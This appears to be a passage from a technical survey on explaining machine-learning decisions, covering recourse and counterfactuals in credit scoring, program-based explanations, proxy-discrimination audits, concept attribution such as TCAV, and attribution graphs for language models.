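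In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve her with two loans or with none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

Cheon and colleagues then checked the explanations lenders commonly give. They trained models on three credit datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each applicant a model refused. The table shows the logistic regression results as percentages of refused applicants.

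| | Home-equity loans (FICO) | German credit | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feasible change leads to approval | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Changing one feature can be enough | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Only changing several features works | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| SHAP list has no feature that works alone | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| Same, using only changeable features | 70.3 | 65.1 | 33.1 |
| LIME list has no feature that works alone | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |

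The 77.3% for home-equity loans makes SHAP look worse than it is, because for 59% of these applicants, changing no single feature would have led to approval. Among applicants who did have such a feature, the SHAP list included at least one for about 55% on the home-equity data, 73% on Give Me Credit, and none on the German data. Leaving out unchangeable features helps, but changing many of the remaining ones still doesn't lead to approval.

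The test also counts a list as a failure when it correctly names features that a person has to change together. Under the AND rule, both features have a responsiveness of zero, even for an applicant who could change both. Datta and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced inputs one at a time. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning such applicants that changing one feature won't be enough.

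If no change the applicant could make would reverse the refusal, one proposal is to withhold the explanation and notify the developers or a regulator. This would be hard to reconcile with Regulation B, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal whether or not the applicant can act on them. Responsiveness scores would therefore work better alongside those reasons in a refusal notice than in place of them.

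Even a feature that can reverse the decision isn't much help if the notice doesn't say how far to change it, or in which direction. In a further experiment with a tree-based model, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. For another applicant, who had a monthly income of $4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations contained even one feature that could reverse the decision on its own, kept doing so beyond some threshold, and did so in the direction people would expect.

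### Changing a record and changing a life

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people change their circumstances, not the entries in a model. One action often changes several entries at once. In a version of their main example with made-up numbers, a lender awards one point per $1,000 of income and ten points per year in the current job, and requires 80 points. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in the job for two years has 70 points, so the counterfactual is an extra $10,000 of income.

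If the applicant takes a new job at $65,000, their time in the current job drops to zero and the total falls to 65 points, so the lender refuses again. If the applicant stays another six months and gets a $5,000 raise, half the recommended amount, the total is 55 + 25 = 80, which is enough. The explanation was correct about the model, but following it could make the applicant worse off.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also point out that independence is a reasonable assumption when people look for errors in their data. If a bank has recorded the wrong income, correcting it changes only that entry.

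Recent work agrees with Barocas and colleagues on advice about the future. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) treats a recommendation as an action whose effects spread to other features through a causal model. It cites earlier proofs that ignoring these effects can lead to worse recommendations, and it describes counterfactuals without a causal model as useful mainly for auditing and debugging. But to use this approach, a bank would need to know what causes what in its applicants' lives, which its lending records alone can't establish.

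A change can also reverse the prediction without making the applicant more likely to repay. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that changing a person's features may also change their true outcome. Earning more probably makes someone more likely to repay, but getting a telephone, which is part of one of Ustun and colleagues' flipsets for the German data, probably doesn't. If many applicants followed that advice, having a telephone would become a weaker predictor of repayment, and the lender would have reason to retrain its model. Applicants who had acted on the old explanation could then be refused again. Wachter and colleagues have argued that lenders should treat a counterfactual as a promise and approve anyone who makes the recommended change, even if the model has changed by then.

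Barocas and colleagues also question how explanations compare changes. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could recommend different changes to the same person, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. A parent with a new baby may find it much harder to change jobs than a single person.

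An explanation chosen because it is easy to act on can leave out the main reason for a refusal. If a decision depended largely on race but slightly lower debts would have reversed it, the easiest counterfactual mentions only the debts. The applicant learns how to get the loan but not that they have grounds for a complaint. Barocas and colleagues therefore think principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes, and an applicant may need both.

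The lender also chooses which outcome the explanation aims for. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate and leave out how to get a lower one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the broader criticism that researchers studying recourse usually start from a goal someone has already set, such as getting credit or a job, and don't ask whether it is right for the person.

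To give advice that suits each applicant, a lender would have to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because people would have to give up their privacy to get an explanation meant to give them more control. Lenders could instead offer many alternatives, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes. But with enough attempts, applicants could reconstruct the model, and lenders that want to keep it secret are unlikely to allow that.

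## Explanations written as programs or found in a model's code

Applicants who try many changes on a lender's model are working out its rule one case at a time. A short program could give them the rule directly, including any "and" or "or" that the scores leave out. Two often-cited proposals use programs in different ways. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, write a new program that imitates the model's answers around one case, without reading the model's code. An applicant could read this new program. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search the model's own program for an expression that stands in for a protected attribute such as race or gender. Their search is a tool for auditors with full access to the model.

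### Writing a program from a model's answers

As they did with LIME, Singh and colleagues begin by running the model on random variations of the case. They then look for a program instead of a linear formula:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathcal L(f,p,Z,\Pi_x)+\Omega(p)$$

Here *f* is the model, *p* is a candidate program and *Z* is the set of variations. The loss *L* measures how far the program's answers differ from the model's. As in LIME, *Π*ₓ gives more weight to variations close to the case and *Ω* penalises complexity.

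The programming language has the values true and false, the operators "and", "or" and "not", numbers, arithmetic, if-then-else, and the features of the case. It has no loops, recursion or variables, but it can still express a decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula. Singh and colleagues wrote examples of each by hand to show that they remain readable as programs.

In the prototype, *Ω* is 0 for programs with fewer than eight nodes and infinite for all others. A node is one element of the expression, such as an operator or a feature. The loss is the negative of a weighted F1 score, which is high when the program gives a positive answer in the same cases as the model. The software searches for a good program by adding, removing or replacing nodes at random. It uses simulated annealing, which often accepts changes for the worse early on, to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often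 as the search continues.

For the two lending rules from the start, the programs would be:

```
Old and HighIncome
Old or HighIncome
```

The two programs each have three nodes and differ in one word. From them, the applicant whose scores were split evenly under both rules can see whether she has to change one thing or two.

The software can find this difference only if some of the variations change both features. Under the AND rule, changing one feature at a time produces only refusals, so a program that refuses everyone would fit all of them.

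The limit of seven nodes is also tight. For the bank that approves applicants who meet exactly one condition, the obvious program has eight:

```
(Old or HighIncome) and not (Old and HighIncome)
```

Writing it as "if old, then not high income, otherwise high income" takes only five nodes. But if a comparison such as "age at least 60" counts as three nodes, two comparisons joined by "and" use all seven. For most models, the search can therefore find only an approximation.

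Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on census income data and hospital readmissions data. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest (a collection of trees) and a logistic regression, and generated a program to explain each model's prediction for one person. They drew the decision tree next to its program so readers could compare the two. The decision tree's program was compact and accurate on the census data, and almost correct on the hospital data, where it assumed that the patient was alive. The random forests needed more complicated programs.

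These examples show that the method can produce short programs. Singh and colleagues left a user study to future work, so they didn't establish whether readers understand such programs better than a list of weights. They point out that a growing number of people can read code, but most loan applicants probably can't.

### Rules as a simpler form of program

Anchors, an extension of LIME, replaces the linear formula with a single rule. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes how Anchors builds a rule at random that covers as many cases as possible while meeting a required level of precision. Precision is the share of covered cases in which the model gives the same decision.

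Such a rule can correctly explain a refusal and still be bad advice. Under the AND rule, "young" is enough to guarantee a refusal, so an anchor for our applicant need not mention income. She might conclude that she only has to wait, and then be refused again because her income is still low. Under the OR rule, the anchor would have to include both youth and low income, because neither alone guarantees a refusal.

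Guidotti and colleagues' method, LORE, adds the missing advice. It creates a set of cases similar to the person's using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters records and keeps the most suitable ones. Half of the set is meant to have the same decision as the person and half the opposite one. LORE then trains a small decision tree on these cases. The person's path through the tree gives the reason for the decision, and the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes become "counterfactual rules".

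In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks to borrow 10,000. The explanation has three parts:

- The model refuses people aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000.
- It would approve the loan if the applicant were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less.
- It would also approve the loan if the applicant had a job as a clerk and owned a car.

This is more informative than a single counterfactual because each rule covers a range of cases. But the rules describe the small tree, not the model. In another of their examples, about predicting reoffending, the reason for a high-risk label includes "race = African-American". That should prompt an investigation but, as with the Chicago risk scores, it doesn't prove that the model uses race.

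A more recent tool, *ReasonX* (2026), lets people query a surrogate tree. It runs the original model to measure how faithful the resulting contrastive rules are, so users at least know how far they can rely on the tree.

In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tried to recover a general rule for a model's behaviour instead of one that holds only near a single case. They trained a small neural network to decide whether a self-driving car should stop or go at a traffic light. The training data followed fixed rules, such as stopping if the light is red and less than 60 metres away, with 2% noise.

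RICE ran the network at one-metre steps from 0 to 100 metres and kept the two ends of the range and the points where the answer changed. A program synthesiser then searched for a logic program consistent with these points. It recovered the correct rule for the red light from four points. The full problem was too large for the synthesiser, so the amber and green lights were left out, and it also failed on networks with an accuracy below 90%.

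The points alone were informative. At an amber light, the network stopped the car between 9 and 78 metres, while the rule used in training was 10 to 80 metres.

Paçacı and colleagues also translated the program for the red light into English. The program was right, but the printed sentence reverses the two actions, so the car goes when it is closer than 60 metres and stops when it is further away. A mistake like this is easier to miss in a sentence than in a program, because anyone can run a program and compare its answers with the network's.

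### Searching the model's own program

Programs and rules of this kind can show what a model does, but not how it computes its results. This matters when someone suspects a lender of using race without recording it. Anupam Datta and colleagues developed a way to search for such indirect use, building on QII, which he and Shayak Sen had helped create.

Datta and colleagues first write the model as a program. A decision tree becomes a series of nested if-then-else statements, and a linear classifier becomes a sum that the program compares with a threshold. The search then cuts one expression out of the program and puts a variable in its place. They call this a decomposition. The expression that was cut out, *p*₁, is an intermediate calculation, and *p*₂ is the rest of the program, which takes the result of *p*₁ as an input.

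The expression counts as a proxy in use if it passes two tests. The first is association with the protected attribute *Z*:

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

*X* is the value of the expression, and *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known. *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 if *X* and *Z* determine each other and 0 if they are independent.

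A high score requires prediction in both directions. With enough features, almost any model's inputs can together predict race, so a one-way test would flag nearly all models.

The second test is influence. It is the QII of the intermediate result, meaning the chance that the decision changes when the program receives the value of *p*₁ from another randomly chosen person:

$$\iota(p_1,p_2)=\Pr\bigl(p_2(X,p_1(X))\neq p_2(X,p_1(X'))\bigr)$$

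In this formula, *X* is one person's full record and *X*′ is another's. If association reaches a threshold *ε* and influence reaches a threshold *δ*, the software returns the expression and its position in the program. Datta and colleagues call this pair a witness.

The software can identify a specific line of code, but it can't judge whether the use is acceptable, so a person has to decide. US law allows some practices that disadvantage a protected group if they are a business necessity, and it doesn't treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy even when it is highly correlated with race.

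### Two banks and four ZIP codes

Datta and colleagues illustrate the difference between harmless and hidden use with a bank that knows its customers' ZIP codes and how interested they are in a loan. Suppose everyone in ZIP codes w1 and w2 is white, everyone in b1 and b2 is Black, and all four have the same population. Half of the people in each ZIP code are very interested in a loan.

The first bank makes offers in w1 and b1, perhaps because both are suburbs. The second makes offers to interested people in the white areas and to uninterested people in the Black areas, who are unlikely to accept. In this version of the example, the disguise works perfectly.

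| ZIP code | Interest in a loan | Offer from first bank | Offer from second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | high | yes | yes |
| w1 | low | yes | no |
| w2 | high | no | yes |
| w2 | low | no | no |
| b1 | high | yes | no |
| b1 | low | yes | yes |
| b2 | high | no | no |
| b2 | low | no | yes |

Neither bank uses race as an input. Both make offers to half of their white customers and half of their Black customers, so neither bank's offers are correlated with race. Randomly replacing the ZIP code changes the offer half of the time at either bank, so QII gives the ZIP code the same influence at both.

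The programs differ, though. The first bank's test is "ZIP code is w1 or b1", which has an association of 0 with race. The second bank's program contains the test "ZIP code is w1 or w2", which has an association of 1 and an influence of 1/2. The search returns this test as a witness.

An auditor could also catch the second bank without seeing its code by looking only at people who are highly interested in a loan, because the bank makes offers to all the white people in that group and none of the Black people. But she would have to know which group to check, and there are many possible groups with a real model.

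The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the threshold. Both programs contain the whole ZIP code as an expression. The ZIP code fully identifies race, but each racial group has two possible ZIP codes, so the association is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 or lower, the search would flag the harmless bank too. The problem shrinks when there are more ZIP codes. With 1,024 equally common ones, split evenly between the two groups, the association would be 0.1.

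### Why inputs and outputs aren't enough

It would be convenient to define proxy use by a model's inputs and outputs alone, since two models that always give the same answers would then get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can satisfy four reasonable conditions:

1. If the protected attribute is an input and affects the output, the model uses it.
2. If a calculation always gives the same value as an input, replacing the input with that calculation doesn't remove the use.
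3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference.
4. If all the inputs together are independent of the protected attribute, the model doesn't use it.

The proof is in a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017). Let *X* and *Z* be independent coin tosses, where *Z* is the protected attribute. Let *Y*, written *X* ⊕ *Z*, be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three variables are independent.

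A model that computes *Y* ⊕ *Z* uses *Z*, by the first condition. Adding *X* as an idle input changes nothing, by the third. By the second, the model still uses *Z* if it calculates *Y* from *X* and *Z*. But then

$$Y\oplus Z=(X\oplus Z)\oplus Z=X$$

because the second *Z* cancels the first. *Z* no longer affects the output, so the third condition allows its removal without changing the verdict. The remaining model simply returns *X*, which is independent of *Z*, so by the fourth condition it doesn't use *Z*. This contradicts the earlier steps.

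Datta and colleagues therefore base their definition on how the program is written. As a result, two programs that always give the same output can be classified differently. The search would not flag the program *X*, but it would flag (*X* ⊕ *Z*) ⊕ *Z*, because changing only one of the two occurrences of *Z* alters the output. A human judge would have to decide whether that counts as using *Z*.

The theorem also limits what an auditor can learn from programs like those Singh and colleagues write. Even a program that imitates a model perfectly could contain a proxy that the model lacks, or the reverse. The program can be strong evidence about the model's decisions, but an auditor can determine whether the model's intermediate steps include a proxy only from the model's own code.

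### Detection and repair on real data

In one experiment, Datta and colleagues imagined a bank that lends to people with a high predicted income. They trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records after removing gender. The tree first tested a person's relationship status in the household, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". Using their search, the researchers found that this test was strongly associated with gender.

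The repair software tries replacing the offending expression, or expressions close to it, with a constant. It chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least among those that bring the association or influence below the threshold. Here it kept the relationship test and replaced a test of education further down one of the branches, which left the relationship test with much less influence. The repaired program met the formal requirement, but an applicant who read it would still find a test that often reveals gender.

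Removing a suspicious feature and retraining may not work either. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues treated marital status as the protected attribute and removed it from the same census data. Relationship status was a strong proxy for it, so they removed that too. The retrained tree contained a new proxy, a combined test for people of one sex, aged 31 or under, with capital losses of at most $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both 0.1. The repair software removed this proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

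The two papers also describe cases in which the human judgement matters more than the search. The researchers made these judgements themselves.

| What the model predicts | Protected attribute | Proxy found | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use in Indonesia, for advertising | Religion | Low level of education | Potentially concerning |
| Whether a student's grades will suffer | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable, because study time is relevant |
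| Who has a student loan, for advertising | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Who has a credit card, for advertising | Health | Income of at most 33,315 | Justifiable |
| Credit approval in Japan | Gender | Being jobless | Could count as a business necessity |

In the Japanese case, the data came with an expert's rules, one of which refused credit to unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the 125 applications with gender left out. The tree's decisions had an association of only 0.005 with gender, but its test for unemployment had an association of 0.020.

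A similar pattern appears in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotions in the New Haven fire department. The association with race was 0.044 for the promotion rule as a whole, but 0.051 and 0.060 for its two branches, which covered candidates for lieutenant and captain. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was a non-minority candidate. Examining the branches therefore revealed more than the overall result did. But the differences are small and the data cover only 118 firefighters, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as a test.

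In a more direct test in the companion paper, Datta and colleagues trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the second into the first at random positions. The search found the planted proxy every time. They acknowledge that this isn't surprising, because they had already proved that the search finds every case that meets their definition.

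The number of predictions that changed after repair is more informative. As the planted proxy's influence increased, the share of students who got the same prediction before and after repair fell roughly in proportion. Removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

### What the search can miss

The auditor needs the model's code, a representative dataset and each person's protected attribute. Lenders often don't record race, so an auditor may have to infer it first. Datta and colleagues argue that this inference is justified because its purpose is to prevent misuse. They suggest that an internal auditor or a trusted outsider do the audit if the model is a trade secret.

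Proxies spread over several parts of a program are harder to find. The software can group terms in a sum, so it would detect that two terms of a linear formula together form a proxy. But it doesn't combine many different expressions that each have a weak influence, even if their joint influence is large.

A dishonest company could exploit this. The second bank could replace its test for "w1 or w2" with separate tests for w1 and w2 that lead to the same offers. Each test's association with race would then be only about 0.21. The whole ZIP code would still have an association of 0.5, but it has the same association at the harmless bank. Datta and colleagues assume that the company cooperates, and they don't claim that their method can withstand deliberate evasion.

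Size is another obstacle. The number of expressions to check grows in proportion to the size of a decision tree, but it grows exponentially with the number of terms in a logistic regression, because any group of terms can count as an expression. A deep neural network can in principle be written in the same language, but the program would be far too large to search, and a single addition or multiplication inside it would mean little to a human judge.

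### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write programs that imitate parts of such networks. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each word draws on other words in the text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's behaviour on example texts and asked it to write Python programs that reproduced that behaviour. They then showed Claude where its best program had worked well and badly, and let it revise the program once. The final library contained 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150.

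Hayes and colleagues measured how much each program's attention pattern overlapped with the real one. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. But the best program had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. Many heads seem to follow a few general patterns, such as attending mainly to the first word, and the language model often failed to describe the particular head it had been shown.

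Hayes and colleagues also put the programs into the networks in place of the real heads, which is a stronger test than comparing patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type increased it by more than 1,000% when they replaced 5 to 10% of the heads. The good result is partly due to replacing the best-matched heads first. In TinyLlama, switching off the same heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were off.

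A program that matches a model's answers may still compute them differently. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a language model to explain wrong answers to grid puzzles. The language model edits a correct program until the program produces the observed mistake, and the researchers accept the edited program only if its output matches the wrong answer closely enough. This rules out explanations that don't fit, but many errors in reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer.

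More examples make a coincidence less likely but don't rule it out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of cases from agreement on every possible case, which is often much harder to guarantee. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models with the substitutes researchers use to study them and found that agreement in answers doesn't guarantee agreement in attribution scores.

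*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a test closer to the problem of explaining a bank's model. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could query each model but not see its code. It had to write a formula that reproduced the model's output and list any problems it found. The formula could contain linear terms, terms that take effect above a cut-off, and products of two features, so it could express interactions but was not a general program.

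On patients the models had not trained on, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' output on average. A simpler formula fitted by an analyst accounted for 95.9%. Both did worst on neural networks, accounting for 94.1% and 92.5% respectively. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the internal weights of two of the networks, which barely helped.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. A script Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's other reports were less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these failures described real features of the model that were too small or too local to pass, but 15% of all checked reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

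An explanation can also be faithful to a model but false about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the unaltered models, and only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) similarly found that surrogates can match a neural network closely and still miss what makes it predict better than simpler models.

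The formulas sacrificed readability for accuracy. Half of them had 128 terms or more, compared with 42 in the analyst's formula and at most seven nodes in the programs of Singh and colleagues. Liu and Yang describe their formulas as something to test, not something a clinician could understand at a glance.

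## Attributing decisions to human concepts

A short rule is readable only if its terms mean something to the reader. "Old and HighIncome" is clear because both terms are ordinary words, but the same rule written with the column names x12 and x31 would be useless to an applicant. Attribution scores for such columns, or for the brightness of single pixels in an image classifier, can be correct and still explain nothing to the reader. Some researchers therefore assign scores to concepts people recognize instead of to the raw inputs.

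### Readable features in tables

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe five projects in which they explained models to people such as social workers and surgeons. In one, child welfare staff decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the staff saw how much each feature contributed to the score. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen the features by hand and described them in words.

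The wording of the explanations was part of the problem. Many models can't use a category such as gender directly, so developers split it into several true-or-false columns. The staff had to read entries like "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before showing explanations, so that "gender is male: TRUE" becomes "gender: male". They also suggest returning standardised values to their original units, marking values that software filled in, and adding up closely related counts.

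Some of these changes also affect the scores. In a linear model, the contributions of the gender columns can be added together, but other models need a joint score for the set, as in QII. Adding up counts can also hide the fact that some of them lower the score. Suppose a model adds three points for each referral for physical abuse, adds two for sexual abuse and subtracts one for emotional abuse. A family with one referral of each kind gets four points for "referrals", and the reader will probably assume that every referral raised the risk.

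A feature with a clear label may still not make sense. One expert noticed that missing birth dates for both parents greatly lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The label was easy to understand, and the contribution may well have been correct. Leaving this feature out to make the explanation more convincing would be a mistake, because the feature may point to a problem in the data.

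More abstract features aren't always easier to interpret either. Clinicians who wanted to predict complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals, such as pulse over time. These lessons come from experience rather than controlled comparisons. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on interpretable features, and only one directly measured interpretability in a user study.

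### What people learn from pixel scores

Images have no coded columns to turn back into categories. Scores for text are easier to interpret because words have meanings. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of LIME and SHAP that score each word, although with SHAP it is unclear what should replace a removed word. A score for "not" or "bad" may also reveal little about the effect of the phrase "not bad".

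In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested what people learn from attribution scores for pixels. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions printed on them. The captions were always right in one training set and less reliable in others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the caption.

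They then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the most important pixels, and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. The answers were right about which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The experiment can't show whether people misread good maps or were given poor ones. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, so poor maps may be part of the problem.

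### Testing a concept chosen by a person

Their own method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), scores a concept instead of pixels. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst takes five steps:

1. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer, meaning the numbers that its units produce. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
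3. For each zebra photograph, she calculates whether the network's zebra score rises or falls when the activations move slightly in that direction.
4. She calculates the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.
5. She repeats the process with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and checks that the share differs reliably from one half.

The third step uses the formula

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

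where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations for photograph *x*, *h* computes the zebra score from those activations, and *v* is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. In a made-up layer with two units, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8) and let the slope of the zebra score be (0.5, −0.1). The sensitivity is then 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so moving towards "striped" raises the score. If this happens for 80 out of 100 zebras, the TCAV score is 0.8.

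The TCAV score uses only the sign of the model's sensitivity to a concept on each image, not its size. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra image would score 1, higher than a concept with a large positive effect on only some of them. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities instead.

The fifth step is necessary because any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of the GoogLeNet image classifier, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until this test ruled it out. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and, more worryingly, "female" for aprons, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. With the captioned photographs, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But the 50 participants saw only saliency maps, so it is unclear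 whether they would have done better with TCAV.

The method was also useful for a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild cases, the method gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the network to give less weight to these aneurysms. She could suggest this because the explanation used her own diagnostic terms.

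Whether a concept's name is accurate still depends on the photographs the analyst chose. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties. A high score for "CEO" might therefore reflect suits instead. Random comparison sets can't reveal this, because suits would have a consistent effect too. The analyst also has to think of the right concept before testing it.

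### Finding influential units first

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, start with the network rather than with human concepts. They look for the internal units with the most influence, then examine what those units represent. Two of the group, Datta and Sen, also worked on QII.

They divide the network at one layer. The first part, *h*, turns an image into activations *z*, and the second part, *g*, turns those into the quantity of interest. The influence of unit *j* is the average slope of *g* with respect to that unit:

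$$\chi_j=\int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx$$

*P* determines which images count. It can cover a single photograph or every photograph of a class.

As in QII, the explanation depends heavily on the quantity of interest. When Leino and colleagues asked why a network had labelled a photograph "sports car", the two most influential units corresponded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has. When they instead measured influence on the difference between the scores for "sports car" and "convertible", the most influential unit corresponded to the hard top.

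Choosing the most active units would be simpler, but a unit can be very active without affecting the decision. To compare the two approaches, Leino and colleagues kept only the selected units in one layer and tested whether the reduced network still recognised a class. The table shows the share of each class that the reduced network found. It produced no false positives.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
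|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

These are the best results the researchers got after trying different numbers of units. Choosing units by influence still did better than choosing them by activation in all five classes. As few as 1% of the units matched the full network when chosen by influence, while choosing by activation required at least half.

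This test supports the influence scores but not the names given to units. The researchers chose the name "hard top" by looking at the highlighted parts of photographs, and didn't check whether the unit also responds to other things.

### Following a decision through a language model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A single unit in these models often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers, at Anthropic, train a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has many more units, which are easier to interpret, and only a few are active at any time. The researchers call these units features, but here they are called "internal features" to distinguish them from a model's inputs. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, had 30 million internal features.

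For a particular prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to later ones and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a network of internal features joined by numerical influences. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w* is its effect on *t* per unit of activity. The influences on *t* add up to its total input, so the graph is a chain of linear explanations. To make this work, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. They then remove the least important parts of the graph, name the remaining features, and put similar ones into groups.

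In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Scores for the words in the prompt couldn't show whether the model had worked out the state first, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which together with "capital" features promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

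The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active and the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second result supports the features' labels as well as their influence on the answer, because it is what one would expect if the features represented the states.

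Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so other answers may not have such neat explanations.

### A wrong score or a wrong name

One risk with an attribution graph is that its influence scores are wrong because they describe the substitute model rather than the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with what happened when they switched off the first feature of each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. They also found that differences between the substitute and the original grew considerably over several layers.

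Attribution graphs omit some influences. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method doesn't explain.

The name given to a feature can also be wrong. While studying how the model calculates 36 + 59, the researchers found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They had mistaken features of this kind for features representing sums that end in 5, based on ordinary text examples. They could correct such mistakes by examining the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

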